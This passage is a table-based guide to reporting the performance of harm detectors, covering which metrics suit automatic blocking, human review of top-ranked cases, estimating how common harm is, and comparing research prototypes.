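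A research prototype may have no operator and no set costs for misses and false alarms. Researchers can still report the numbers of hits, misses and false alarms at several thresholds so that readers can apply their own costs.

| Decision | Choose by | Report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Block automatically | Expected cost at a frozen threshold, or recall at the highest false-positive rate that users will accept | The assumed cost of a miss and the break-even cost against the next-best detector; the base rate; the false-positive rate on fresh harmless cases; whether the unit is a message, a conversation or a task |
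| Have people review the top k | Number of harmful cases among the top k | The value of k and how often reviewers work through it; an estimate of all harmful cases, to give recall; recall for the most severe cases; how much harm a review prevents |
| Estimate how common harm is | Ratio of recall to the false-positive rate, or a weighted sample labelled by people | The uncertainty in both rates; the traffic used to measure them; an interval for the base rate |
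| Compare research prototypes | ROC curves on logarithmic axes, and recall at an alarm budget fixed in advance | The four counts at several thresholds; the source and size of the benign pool; the number of harmful cases; the number of distinct scores; results for each kind of harm; AUROC, for comparison with older work |
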